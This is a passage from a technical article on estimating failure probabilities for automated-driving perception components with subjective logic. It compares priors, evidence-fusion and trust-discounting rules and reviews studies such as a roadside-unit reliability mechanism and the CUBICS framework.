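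The choice affects reliability estimates whenever engineers divide failures into kinds. Suppose they record four kinds of lidar failure, such as late detections and wrong positions, and observe none of them in 200 encounters. With five equally likely outcomes and W = 5, the expected probability of any failure is 2.0%, compared with 0.5% when failure was a single outcome. With W = 2 it is still 0.8%, although the evidence is the same in all three cases. To avoid this, the engineers can first choose a base rate for failure as a whole and then divide it among the four kinds.

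### What the notation adds

Once W and the base rate are fixed, an opinion contains the same information as the corresponding Beta distribution, so an analyst who writes down a prior and two counts has everything in the opinion.

The notation has two advantages. First, it keeps the prior separate from the evidence. The lidar's Beta distribution, with parameters 201 and 1, could come from 200 successes with a base rate of 0.5 or from about 199 successes and one failure with a base rate of 0.99. The opinions differ in these two cases, even though the final distribution is the same. Second, it has operators that take opinions as inputs and return a new opinion. Some combine or weaken the opinions of different sources, and others propagate opinions through the gates of a fault tree.

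In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) argue that much of subjective logic renames existing ideas. Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty already exist in Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to sets of possibilities. One of the three numbers is redundant, because they add up to one. Without its base rate, which Jøsang only added in 2001, an opinion therefore amounts to an interval from b to 1 − d. There are many ways to turn such an interval into a single probability, so Dezert and colleagues reject the idea of a unique "expected" probability.

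The redundancy is harmless. The last point matters most for opinions that an expert states directly. If an opinion comes from counts instead, b + a·u is the mean of the Beta distribution, so anyone who accepts the prior has a reason to use it.

The interval can mislead, however. For the lidar's failure probability it runs from 0 to 0.99%, but with a uniform prior there is a 14% chance that the true value is higher, so the upper end is not a safe limit. For the camera the interval runs from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the chance that it contains the true value is only about 44%. Jøsang has argued that belief functions can estimate probabilities but not set bounds on them. Dezert and colleagues dispute this, but these figures support Jøsang's view for opinions built from test counts.

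### The base rate when there are no failures

If a component has never failed in testing, its disbelief is zero and its expected failure probability is (1 − a)·u. The evidence determines u, and the assessor chooses a, the base rate of success. The next table shows how the estimates change with a for fixed test results and W.

| Base rate of success | Camera (2 failures in 1,000) | Lidar (0 in 200) | Planner (0 in 500) |
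|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 0.99 | 0.20% | 0.01% | 0.004% |

Raising the base rate from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the camera's estimated miss probability by a third and the lidar's by a factor of 50. With a base rate of 0.5, the lidar would have needed about 9,900 more encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate. The lidar had looked less reliable than the camera, and now looks 20 times as reliable. Its uncertainty, u, is 0.0099 in every row, so someone who checks only u will not notice the change.

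The base rate matters even when the prior weight W is 2, equivalent to only two observations, because it also affects the shape of the prior. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.99, the Beta distribution before any test has parameters of 0.02 for failure and 1.98 for success. This prior gives a 77% chance that the failure probability is below one in a million, and that chance rises to 85% after the lidar's 200 encounters. Engineers who enter 0.99 as the base rate and leave W at 2 adopt this belief, though few would state it as a partial prior.

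### Choosing the base rate and the prior weight

Jøsang and colleagues distinguish default base rates, which treat all outcomes as equally likely, from realistic ones, which come from background data. In their example, a patient walks into a hospital. A default base rate of 0.5 for a particular infection would be far too high, so a doctor should use the infection rate in the population.

For a component, the corresponding population would be earlier components of the same kind. Engineers seldom have good records of these components, but if they do, they can use the records to set the prior weight as well. Suppose, as an invented example, that earlier lidar detectors had an average failure probability of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between detectors. A Beta distribution with that mean and spread has a prior weight W of about 395. After 200 encounters without a miss,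 the new lidar's expected failure probability is then 0.66%.

With W = 2 and the same base rate of 0.99, the expected failure probability after 200 successes was 0.01%. A small prior weight is the less cautious choice here because the expected failure probability after n demands without a failure is (1 − a)·W/(n + W), which decreases as W decreases. A large W keeps the estimate near the 1% seen in earlier detectors, even after 200 successes, while a small W lets it fall almost to zero.

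An assessor can often justify a mean but has no data on the spread. *Finding a Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Distribution Using Least Squares* describes a compromise for this case, the constrained noninformative prior. It fixes the mean and uses the principle of maximum entropy to make the distribution otherwise as uninformative as possible, so that sparse data can still change the estimate. For a mean failure probability of 1%, this prior is close to a Beta distribution equivalent to half a failure in 50 demands. With this prior, the lidar's expected failure probability is about 0.2%.

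de Campos and Benavoli, in *Inference with Multinomial Data*, argue for weaker priors, judging estimates by their mean squared error. That criterion treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. For a safety assessor, an underestimate of the failure probability is usually the worse mistake, and a weak prior makes it more likely when no failures have occurred.

Jøsang and colleagues also mention moving the base rate towards the observed proportions as evidence comes in. For the lidar, this would count the 200 successes twice, and the expected failure probability would approach zero.

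Without usable records, a base rate of 0.5 with W = 2 is a reasonable starting point for a component that has not failed, because it is easy to explain and gives a cautious estimate when the component is good. An assessor who prefers a higher base rate should state the evidence for it and give the estimate under both. If the decision to use the component depends on which base rate is right, the test was too short to settle that decision.

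### Reports from other people

The best-known formal objection concerns secondhand evidence. In *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, Muller and Schweitzer (2013) first consider a user who has dealt with a seller several times. They assume that the seller has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well, that all values of this probability are equally likely at first, and that outcomes depend only on this probability. These assumptions lead to the usual Beta distribution, whose parameters are the counts of good and bad outcomes, each plus one. This result confirms the part of subjective logic that turns test results into opinions.

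They then add a recommender, who reports past dealings with the seller but may be lying. If the report is honest, the user can treat its counts as evidence, but if it is a lie, what the user can learn from it depends on how the recommender lies. The result is a weighted sum of Beta distributions, and Muller and Schweitzer prove that this sum is a Beta distribution only if the recommender always lies or always tells the truth. Because subjective logic expresses every result as a single opinion, which is equivalent to a single Beta distribution, it cannot represent such a chain correctly.

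Suppose the lidar's 200 encounters come from an outside laboratory, and the engineers have checked eight of its earlier reports and found them all honest. They then expect the next report to be honest with probability 9/10. If a dishonest report would contain no information, the correct result is a mixture that gives weight 0.9 to the Beta distribution from 200 successes and 0.1 to a uniform distribution. Subjective logic instead uses trust discounting, which weakens the laboratory's opinion according to how much the engineers trust the laboratory.

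| | Weighted sum | Single opinion after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure probability | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Chance that the failure probability is below 1% | 78% | 16% |
| Chance that it is above 50% | 5% | 0.0006% |

The weighted sum and the discounted opinion have the same average but describe different situations. In the weighted sum, the detector is probably very good, with a small chance that the report is worthless and the detector could have any reliability. The discounted opinion describes a detector that has passed about 16 tests, so it almost rules out a terrible detector, even though a false report would leave that possibility open.

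Muller and Schweitzer suggest fixing this by keeping a weighted sum of opinions instead of compressing it into one opinion. But the number of terms multiplies as reports accumulate, so ten reports with two terms each can produce 1,024.

Another reply is that an approximation may work well enough. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, an empirical study, derived new operators for discounting and combining opinions. These operators estimated the credibility of sources better than the alternatives when reports passed through chains. This suggests that the choice of operator matters in practice, though it does not answer the proof.

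*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* extends the objection beyond subjective logic. It argues that if a model combines evidence, handles reports from others, and measures uncertainty by a few plausible rules, its results cannot always agree with consistent beliefs. One of these rules is that added evidence always reduces uncertainty, but if enough sources contradict each other in certain ways, the listener can end up knowing no more than at the start. The paper also constructs a network in which a tiny error in one opinion completely changes the final result. However, it considers such a network unlikely in practice and conjectures that good practical models exist.

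Neither result affects an opinion that engineers build from their own test counts. When they rely on someone else's report, they can keep the cases of an honest and a dishonest source separate until there are too many terms to handle, particularly if the decision depends on the chance that the component is very unreliable.

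## Combining several sources of evidence about one component

Evidence about a component rarely comes from a single test. Engineers may have run a detector on a bench, driven it on public roads, simulated thousands of encounters and asked someone who knows similar detectors. They then need a fusion rule, which combines several bodies of evidence about the same claim into one. A rule that doesn't fit the evidence can overstate how much there is, for example by counting 52 tests as 252.

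### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

Many fusion rules go back to Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. The theory distributes a total mass of one over sets of possibilities. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian, and the cause must be the sensor, the neural network or the data link. After reading a log, an engineer might assign a mass of 0.5 to the sensor, 0.3 to "sensor or network" and 0.2 to the set of all three. The 0.3 represents evidence that rules out the link but doesn't distinguish between the other two causes.

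The belief in a single cause is the mass on that cause alone, and its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that contain it. The sensor has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1. The network has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5.

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

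m(x) = Σ m₁(y)·m₂(z) / (1 − K), summed over all sets y and z whose intersection is x

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for which y and z have nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one.

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample in which two equally reliable doctors examine the same patient.

| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Product | After dividing by 1 − K |
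|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meningitis | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict K is 0.9999. Only meningitis survives, so the rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

One reply is that the zeros cause the problem, because each doctor has declared the other's main diagnosis impossible. Multiplying two ordinary probability distributions would give the same answer. If each doctor moves just 0.01 from the main diagnosis to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives 49% to the tumour, 49% to concussion and 1.5% to meningitis. This result is sensible, but such a small change in the inputs reverses the conclusion, which is uncomfortable.

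Another reply is that the rule, which Jøsang calls the belief constraint operator, suits a different kind of problem. If two friends want to see a film together, and the numbers are their preferences among three films, the right choice is the only film that neither rules out. But doctors' diagnoses are estimates of a fact, and one doctor's estimate should not rule out a diagnosis on its own.

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model leaves out the division by 1 − K. The mass of 0.9999 stays on the empty set, a sign that the sources contradict each other or that the true cause is missing from the list. Making a decision still requires rescaling the remaining mass, which again makes meningitis certain, but the person deciding can see how little the sources agree.

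Other rules move the conflicting mass to a larger set. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) extends one such rule, consensus and compromise fusion, to any number of sources. The rule first keeps the belief that all sources share, which for Zadeh's patient is 0.01 on meningitis. It then assigns the product of two contradictory beliefs to the union of their claims, and rescales. The result is 0.99 on "tumour or concussion" and 0.01 on meningitis, which fairly describes what the two doctors reported.

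### Why Dempster's rule is wrong for test counts

Dempster's rule also gives wrong results when test results agree, not only when they disagree sharply, as in Zadeh's example. Suppose a prototype detector succeeds in 40 encounters on a test track and fails in 2, then succeeds in all 10 on public roads. With a prior weight W of 2, the track opinion has a belief of 0.909, a disbelief of 0.045 and an uncertainty of 0.045. The road opinion has a belief of 0.833, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.167.

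Dempster's rule combines these into a belief of 0.984, with 0.008 each for disbelief and uncertainty. Converted back into counts, that is 250 successes and 2 failures. For opinions built from counts, the rule turns r₁ and r₂ successes into

r₁ + r₂ + r₁·r₂/W

and it does the same with failures. Here the last term adds 200 successes that nobody observed.

The extra term comes from multiplying beliefs together. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a belief of 0.9 can mean a 90% chance that the evidence proves a claim. Two independent pieces of evidence are more likely to provide a proof than one, so combining them quickly reduces the remaining uncertainty. This makes sense for a single fact, such as whether a particular unit contains a recalled chip. But a failure probability is a frequency, so each test should count only once when estimating it.

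### Adding and averaging the counts

Three of subjective logic's fusion rules amount to simple arithmetic on counts. For successes, with the same formulas for failures:

- cumulative fusion: r = r₁ + r₂
- averaging fusion: r = (r₁ + r₂)/2
- weighted fusion: r = (c₁·r₁ + c₂·r₂)/(c₁ + c₂), where c = 1 − u is the confidence of each source

| Rule | Successes | Failures | Uncertainty u | Expected failure probability |
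|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 50 | 2 | 0.037 | 5.6% |
| Averaging | 25 | 1 | 0.071 | 7.1% |
| Weighted | 26.0 | 1.07 | 0.069 | 7.1% |

Cumulative fusion is ordinary Bayesian updating. It counts the prior only once, whereas adding the parameters of the two Beta distributions would count it twice. It requires both opinions to use the same prior weight W.

Cumulative fusion assumes that no observation appears in both sources. Suppose the ten road encounters were already among the first 42. The correct count is then 40 successes and 2 failures, which gives an uncertainty of 0.045 and an expected failure probability of 6.8%. Cumulative fusion would count the ten successes twice and give 0.037 and 5.6%. Averaging does not fix this, because it reduces 42 real tests to 26. The engineers should remove the duplicates before combining the sources.

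An analyst who has only the fused opinion can still remove one source's contribution if that contribution is known. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) rearranges the fusion formulas to do this. For cumulative fusion, the calculation subtracts counts, so removing 10 successes from 50 successes and 2 failures leaves 40 successes and 2 failures.

Averaging suits a different situation, which the same paper describes as two observers who assess the same evidence but may interpret it differently. For example, two engineers review the same 42 recordings, and one finds 2 failures while the other finds 4. Averaging gives 3 failures in 42, which preserves the true amount of evidence, whereas cumulative fusion would count each recording twice and give 6 failures in 84.

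However, averaging weights every source equally. If a third engineer has seen none of the recordings and submits an opinion with an uncertainty of 1, including it in the average reduces the combined evidence from 42 tests to 28. Weighted fusion gives that engineer a weight of zero. van der Heijden and colleagues recommend it for combining many sources that are each confident only in particular situations. Like averaging, it assumes that the sources depend on each other, so it never produces more evidence than the best-informed source had. This wastes evidence when two sources draw on separate tests.

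The order of combination also matters for the two averaging rules. Averaging sources A and B, then averaging the result with C, gives C half the total weight. Van der Heijden and colleagues give formulas that combine all sources at once. They also discuss epistemic cumulative fusion, which adds the evidence and then moves as much belief as possible into uncertainty without changing the expected probability. It is meant for knowledge about a claim rather than records of repeated trials. They advise moving belief into uncertainty only when a decision is due, because doing so after each source gives the latest source too much influence.

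### Expert judgement as evidence

Engineers can use an expert's opinion in the same formulas once they convert it into counts. With W = 2, a belief of 0.998 and an uncertainty of 0.002 correspond to 998 successes. In cumulative fusion, these would outweigh the lidar detector's 200 encounters by almost five to one.

Van der Heijden and colleagues found that earlier formulas for fusing several sources divided by zero when combining at least two dogmatic opinions, which have zero uncertainty and so claim infinitely many observations, with one that had some uncertainty. Their correction discards all the finite evidence and combines only the dogmatic opinions. This is mathematically consistent, but two overconfident experts can then cause every test result to be ignored, so it is safer to refuse dogmatic opinions as inputs.

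Experts also tend to know the test results. If an engineer watches the 42 track encounters and then rates the detector, the rating will partly reflect those encounters, so adding it to the test results counts some of the same evidence twice. The engineers can reduce this risk by asking for an expert's judgement before the tests and using it to set the base rate and prior weight. If they also added it as a separate opinion, they would count the judgement twice.

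### Separate evidence and independent evidence

Two bodies of evidence are separate if no observation belongs to both, but separate evidence is not necessarily independent. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, note that the literature has no well-defined notion of independent evidence. Some authors require sources to measure unrelated features. Škorić and colleagues reject this as too strict because readings from one sensor at different times can also be independent. They call two observations independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other.

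Taken literally, this definition excludes repeated tests of the same component, because one result changes what we expect of the next, which is why testing is useful. With a uniform prior, for example, a detector has a 1/2 chance of succeeding in its first encounter, and a 2/3 chance of succeeding in its second if it succeeded in the first. Cumulative fusion requires only that the outcomes would be independent if we knew the failure probability.

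Separate tests can violate this weaker condition too. If the same faulty labelling tool checked the track and road encounters, it may have overlooked misses in both, giving their successes a common cause. Removing duplicates would not help, because the two tests share no encounters. The engineers would have to check some of the labels by hand, or count the tests as fewer than 52.

The sources must also concern the same failure probability. A simulator has its own operational profile, so ten thousand simulated successes may be separate from the road tests and independent of each other, yet still estimate a failure probability that differs from the one on the road. These conditions apply to evidence about one component and don't cover whether two components fail on the same demands.

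### When the sources disagree

The fusion rules differ most when sources conflict. In another invented case, a detector missed no pedestrians in 200 bench encounters but missed 10 in 50 road encounters. The table gives the uncertainty and the expected failure probability for this case and for the earlier case of 42 track and 10 road encounters.

| Rule | 2 failures in 42 and 0 in 10 | 0 failures in 200 and 10 in 50 |
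|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | u = 3.7%, failure 5.6% | u = 0.8%, failure 4.4% |
| Averaging | u = 7.1%, failure 7.1% | u = 1.6%, failure 4.7% |
| Weighted | u = 6.9%, failure 7.1% | u = 1.6%, failure 4.6% |
| Dempster's rule | u = 0.8%, failure 1.2% | u = 0.05%, failure 0.3% |
| Consensus and compromise | u = 0.8%, failure 6.3% | u = 18.5%, failure 10.1% |

In the conflicting case, cumulative fusion gives a failure probability of 4.4% with low uncertainty. But if the detector failed on 4.4% of road encounters, the chance of 10 or more misses in 50 would be below one in 10,000. The estimate fits neither the bench results nor the road results. Its uncertainty is low because u depends on the number of results, here 250 encounters, and not on whether they agree.

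Consensus and compromise fusion turns conflict between the sources into uncertainty. It assigns contradictory belief to the union of "succeeds" and "fails", which covers every possibility for a yes-or-no claim, so uncertainty rises to 18.5%. When the sources mostly agree, however, the rule understates uncertainty. It multiplies the sources' uncertainties, as Dempster's rule does, and 52 tests end up with the uncertainty of about 260.

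van der Heijden and colleagues apply the rules to three sources whose opinions together represent about 12 observations. Cumulative fusion gives an uncertainty of 0.140, which matches that total, and averaging gives 0.327. Dempster's rule gives 0.078, as if there had been about 24 observations.

The engineers cannot learn from any rule why the detector did worse on the road. The 50 road encounters alone give an expected failure probability of 21% there, and the engineers should not use the bench results to lower that figure until someone has explained the difference. Comparing sources before combining them is a good habit, as is reporting them separately if chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

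### Trust discounting and its ceiling

Some evidence arrives as a report from people whom the engineers only partly trust. Trust discounting multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by a trust value t between 0 and 1, and turns the rest into uncertainty:

b′ = t·b, d′ = t·d, u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

In the version that Škorić and colleagues examine, t is the belief that the source is trustworthy. Converting the result back into counts shows that a report of n tests has the weight of

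n′ = t·W·n / (W + (1 − t)·n)

tests. The following figures use W = 2.

| Successes reported | Count with trust 0.8 | Count with trust 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.0 | 198 |

With trust t = 0.8, ten successful tests count as four and a thousand count as about eight. However many tests succeed, the discounted count stays below W·t/(1 − t). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected failure probability is therefore at least 10%, even if the source reports a million successes.

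When trust itself comes from counts, the ceiling equals the number of good reports, as long as there are no bad ones. For example, a laboratory with eight good reports and no bad ones gets a belief of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and a ceiling of eight. Škorić and colleagues print a limit of a quarter of this number, but their own conversion between opinions and counts gives the full number. They object that the discounted opinion then contains evidence about the source and hardly any of the evidence about the claim.

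The rule's result also depends on how the source groups its data. The laboratory's 1,000 successes count as about eight if it sends them in one report, but as 400 if it sends them in 100 reports of ten and the engineers discount each report before adding them. Škorić and colleagues give the example of Bob, who tests the medicinal effects of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday. Discounting his opinions separately and then fusing them leaves an uncertainty of 0.345, while fusing them before discounting leaves 0.449.

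Standard subjective logic avoids the problem by requiring each trust relation to appear only once in the calculation, so the engineers would have to fuse the laboratory's results before discounting. But some networks of sources who report on each other cannot be written in that form, so the analyst must drop some of the links and lose some evidence.

### Multiplying evidence instead of opinions

Škorić and colleagues propose a repair called evidence-based subjective logic. It keeps cumulative fusion but discounts the counts directly, multiplying successes and failures by the same factor g between 0 and 1. In terms of opinions, this gives

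(g·b, g·d, u) / (g·(b + d) + u)

If g is 0.8, ten successes count as eight and a thousand count as 800. There is no longer a ceiling on how much evidence can count, and the result is the same whether the laboratory sends its evidence in one report or a hundred. Trust now only determines what share of the evidence counts, so using the same trust relation for several reports does not count any evidence twice.

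Whether this is an improvement depends on the reason for the mistrust. Suppose that one test result in five is unusable, at random, because of recording errors. Then a thousand results really contain about 800 good ones, and the repaired rule is right. But suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the laboratory invented the whole report. The expected failure probability is then

0.8 × 1/1,002 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 10.1%

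where 1/1,002 is the estimate from an honest report and 0.5 the estimate without any evidence. Standard discounting also gives 10.1%. The repaired rule gives 1/802, or about 0.12%, which is some 80 times too low. A large enough report can overwhelm almost any doubt about its author. In this case the ceiling is correct, since a longer report is no less likely to be invented. As with any discounted report, though, the single opinion hides the fact that the detector is either very good or untested.

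The repair has other drawbacks. Škorić and colleagues leave the choice of g open, suggesting the belief in the source, the square root of that belief, or the source's expected trustworthiness. For a source with five good reports and five bad ones, g would be 0.42, 0.65 or 0.5 respectively. In a chain of sources, the result also depends on the order of the calculations, though they argue that the direction in which evidence travels determines that order. Making g proportional to the number of good reports restores all the usual algebraic rules, but this choice ignores bad reports and needs a scaling constant larger than the number of good reports behind any opinion in the network.

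They compared the rules in a small invented network in which the last member had made 10 positive and 90 negative observations. Standard discounting passed about 0.3 of an observation to the first member, while the repaired rule, with g equal to belief, passed about 42. Raising the negative observations to 900 increased the negative evidence that reached the first member from 37 to 375 under the repaired rule, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under the standard one. The last link in this chain of recommendations had a record of five good and five bad outcomes, so 42 is not obviously the better figure.

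Škorić and colleagues also used records of 44,796 data transfers between users of a file-sharing program. The repaired rule spread more evidence through the network, and the calculation settled after 24 or 47 rounds, depending on g. A combination of the standard rules had not settled after 1,000 rounds. They consider the wider spread of evidence an advantage of the repaired rule, but acknowledge that there is no correct answer to compare with. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method is practical, but doesn't show whether its estimates are accurate.

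Engineers can use the same multiplication for simulations. Suppose the lidar detector has no misses in 200 real encounters and none in 10,000 simulated ones. If the simulated encounters count in full, the expected failure probability is 0.01%. If each counts as a tenth of a real one, it is 0.08%, and if each counts as a hundredth, 0.33%. Because the fraction determines the estimate almost by itself, engineers need separate evidence for it, such as a comparison of simulated and real results for earlier detectors. A smaller fraction gives a biased simulation less weight but does not remove the bias.

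### Judging data from a roadside unit

Müller, Gabb and Buchholz (2019), in *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information*, applied several of these rules to a real intersection in a city. Buildings hid the crossing road from approaching cars. Laser scanners on poles seven metres high observed the intersection, and a roadside unit sent a list of detected objects to an automated car. The car had to judge, while driving, whether the list was reliable. It ran four tests:

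- The prediction test compares the unit's forecasts of where each object will go with the positions that it later reports. Each forecast is an interval, and the test counts how many intervals the actual path crosses.
- The map test compares the sideways positions of reported objects within each lane with the positions that are typical for that lane, which engineers record when they install the unit.
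- The perception test looks for objects that the car's own sensors detect. A match counts as one success, and an object missing from the unit's list counts as several failures.
- The localization test compares the car's position in the unit's list with the car's own precise satellite positioning. The two must agree within three standard deviations of their combined error.

Successive forecasts for the same object are not independent, so the prediction test applies trust discounting to the resulting opinion, replacing trust with the probability that a forecast brings new information. The same ceiling limits how much a long series of similar forecasts can count. The map test instead discounts each match separately, by a factor of 0.1, before adding it. With W = 2, each match then counts as about 0.07 of an observation, and a hundred matches count as about seven observations. If the car had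 discounted the hundred matches together, they would have counted as only 0.2 of an observation.

The map test detects a mismatch using a degree of conflict, which is the difference between two expected probabilities, multiplied by 1 − u for each source. This measure can reveal shifted positions, but it would be poor at detecting disagreement about rare failures. If two sources give failure probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, their degree of conflict is below 0.01, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

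The car then fuses the four opinions in two stages. First, it uses weighted fusion to combine the prediction test with the map test, since both rely entirely on the unit's own data, and separately to combine the two tests that use the car's sensors. Second, it converts both results into counts and averages them with fixed importance weights. The sensor tests get more weight for the same amount of evidence, but they usually have less evidence because the car can collect it only near the intersection.

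Müller and colleagues recorded 14 approaches on two days and labelled them by hand. The unit worked correctly in seven and showed faults, such as missed objects, in the other seven. The estimated reliability was above 85% in every correct approach and below 75% in every faulty one. In one approach, the estimate from the perception test fell sharply when the car detected a bicycle that the unit had missed, then recovered slowly as correct reports followed. None of the recordings contained a fault that the map test could detect, so Müller and colleagues shifted the reported positions eastwards. The estimate from that test fell as the shift grew and reached zero at 2.25 metres, a shift that would have meant some objects were driving over houses.

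The clean separation is encouraging, but there were only seven faulty sequences. If the sequences are independent, detecting all seven faults is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 35% of faults in general. The gap between 75% and 85% also comes from the same recordings used to show that the method works, so it may not appear in new recordings.

The final percentages are better suited to ranking sequences than to estimating a failure probability. One missing object counts as several failures, and the importance weights change the totals again, so the counts no longer correspond to a number of demands. The study also does not compare its fusion rule with simpler ones, such as adding the counts, so it does not show how much of the success comes from the rule and how much from having four good tests.

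## Separate estimates for separate operating conditions

A single failure probability can be accurate on average but wrong for every operating condition. Suppose that 950 of the camera detector's 1,000 encounters took place by day and 50 at night, and that both misses happened at night. With a uniform prior, the pooled failure probability is 0.3%, while the separate estimates are 0.1% by day and 5.8% at night. The pooled figure is therefore about three times too high for daytime and almost 20 times too low for night.

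Splitting the data makes each estimate less precise, because each condition has fewer observations. The night estimate comes from 50 encounters, and its 95% range runs from 1.2% to 13.5%. The loss of precision is easier to overlook when there are no failures. If engineers divide the lidar detector's 200 failure-free encounters equally among eight conditions, the 95% upper bound rises from 1.5% for the pooled data to 11% in each condition. The expected failure probability in each condition is 1/27, or 3.7%, so the average across conditions is also 3.7%, compared with 0.5% for the pooled estimate. The evidence is the same, but eight uniform priors add eight imaginary failures instead of one.

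### CUBICS step by step

Herd and colleagues' CUBICS framework uses subjective logic to manage these separate estimates. Engineers first choose a few context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day. Each combination of values is one operating condition, so three dimensions with two values each give eight conditions. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each condition.

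Each condition then gets its own opinion about the component, calculated in the usual way from the component's successes and failures under that condition. Another opinion describes how often each condition occurs. CUBICS calculates it by multiplying separate opinions about each dimension, which is correct only if the dimensions are independent. For example, if 4% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.4% for fog at dawn or dusk. But if half of the driving in fog takes place at those hours, the true share is 2%.

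When the vehicle cannot determine which condition it is in, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible conditions in proportion to their probabilities. If the detector misses someone when there is an 80% chance that it is dry and a 20% chance that it is raining, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure for the dry condition and 0.2 for the rainy one.

This rule is simple, but it pulls the estimates for different conditions toward each other. A full Bayesian update would also treat the miss as evidence of bad weather, and so would assign more than 0.2 of it to rain. Suppose two conditions are equally common, with failure probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the vehicle is always 80% sure which one it is in and right 80% of the time. As data accumulates, the estimates from fractional counts converge to 3.9% and 7.1% instead of the true values.

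Finally, CUBICS uses subjective logic's deduction operator to combine the opinions about the component into an overall opinion, weighting each condition by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues first tested the framework on an artificial component with a known failure probability in each of eight conditions. They started with no evidence and simulated 5,000 operating cycles. The estimates approached the true values in all eight conditions, and the distributions stayed wider in the rare ones. The simulation shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it did not test the fractional updates because it always revealed the true condition.

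### Pedestrians in rain and fog

The second test used real images. Herd and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and light. The table compares the overall recall for people, 65%, with the recall in three of these conditions.

| Condition | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty u |
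|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

If the 22 people in fog were independent trials, the 95% range for recall there would be 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues cite fog as a condition where recall appears adequate but engineers need more data. The data are thin, but even the top of the range is far below 65%, so they also point to a real weakness.

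However, CUBICS counts each person as a separate trial, even though people in the same image share the same fog, light and camera position. If the 22 people appeared in groups of about four, and misses within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would provide about as much information as nine independent trials. The range would widen to roughly 7% to 56%.

The weighted total has the same expected recall as the pooled estimate, 0.653, because each condition is weighted by its share of the same images. But its uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.000081. For bikes, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. The standard deviation increases by less, from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, a factor of less than five.

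Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate may be overconfident. This is clearly true for a single condition but doubtful for the overall failure probability. If the test demands are independent random draws from the operational profile, each has the same overall chance of failure before its operating condition is known, so the pooled counts already reflect the uncertainty about how often each condition occurs.

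Much of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the prior weights. Each condition has its own W of 2, so the frequency-weighted average of u over K well-tested conditions is about K times the pooled value. With five kinds of weather and three times of day, K would be 15.

### Priors, mislabelled conditions and other limits

To test the effect of the prior, Herd and colleagues raised the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9. On clear days the expected recall changed only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. In fog at dawn or dusk it rose from 0.217 to 0.283, which is noticeable but small compared with the gap between fog and clear weather.

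Wrong condition labels do more damage. In another test, up to half of the clear-day observations were mislabelled as a worse condition. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately, but the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk changed with even a little mislabelling.

With the counts in the table, moving 1% of the clear-day observations into the fog condition adds about 42 people, of whom the detector found about 28. This raises the expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51. Moving 10% raises it to 0.63, close to the recall in clear weather.

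Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases with mislabelling and that false precision is therefore not the main danger. But under the formula for u, uncertainty falls in the condition that receives the extra observations, in this example from 0.083 to 0.030 at 1% mislabelling and to 0.004 at 10%. Engineers should therefore check the labels of rare conditions by hand, which takes little time because there are few images.

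The partition also limits the method. Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 conditions, most of which would have no data. With too few dimensions, a single condition groups together cases that differ, such as people in dark and light clothing at night. CUBICS counts a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away behind a parked van, and it never gives older observations less weight, even if the component's performance has drifted. The experiments assess only one component, so they do not show whether the camera and lidar would fail in the same fog.

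### Dividing the input space into tiny cells

Dong and colleagues make the cells so small that nobody needs to name them. Their method extends a first version by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and replaces the integral for a classifier's failure probability λ with a weighted sum over cells:

λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ

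Here λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies a random input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. Dong and colleagues explain the calculation with points on a square, where each point belongs to one of two classes.

1. They measure how close together points of different classes come, and make the cells slightly smaller than that, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. This produces 250 × 250 cells.
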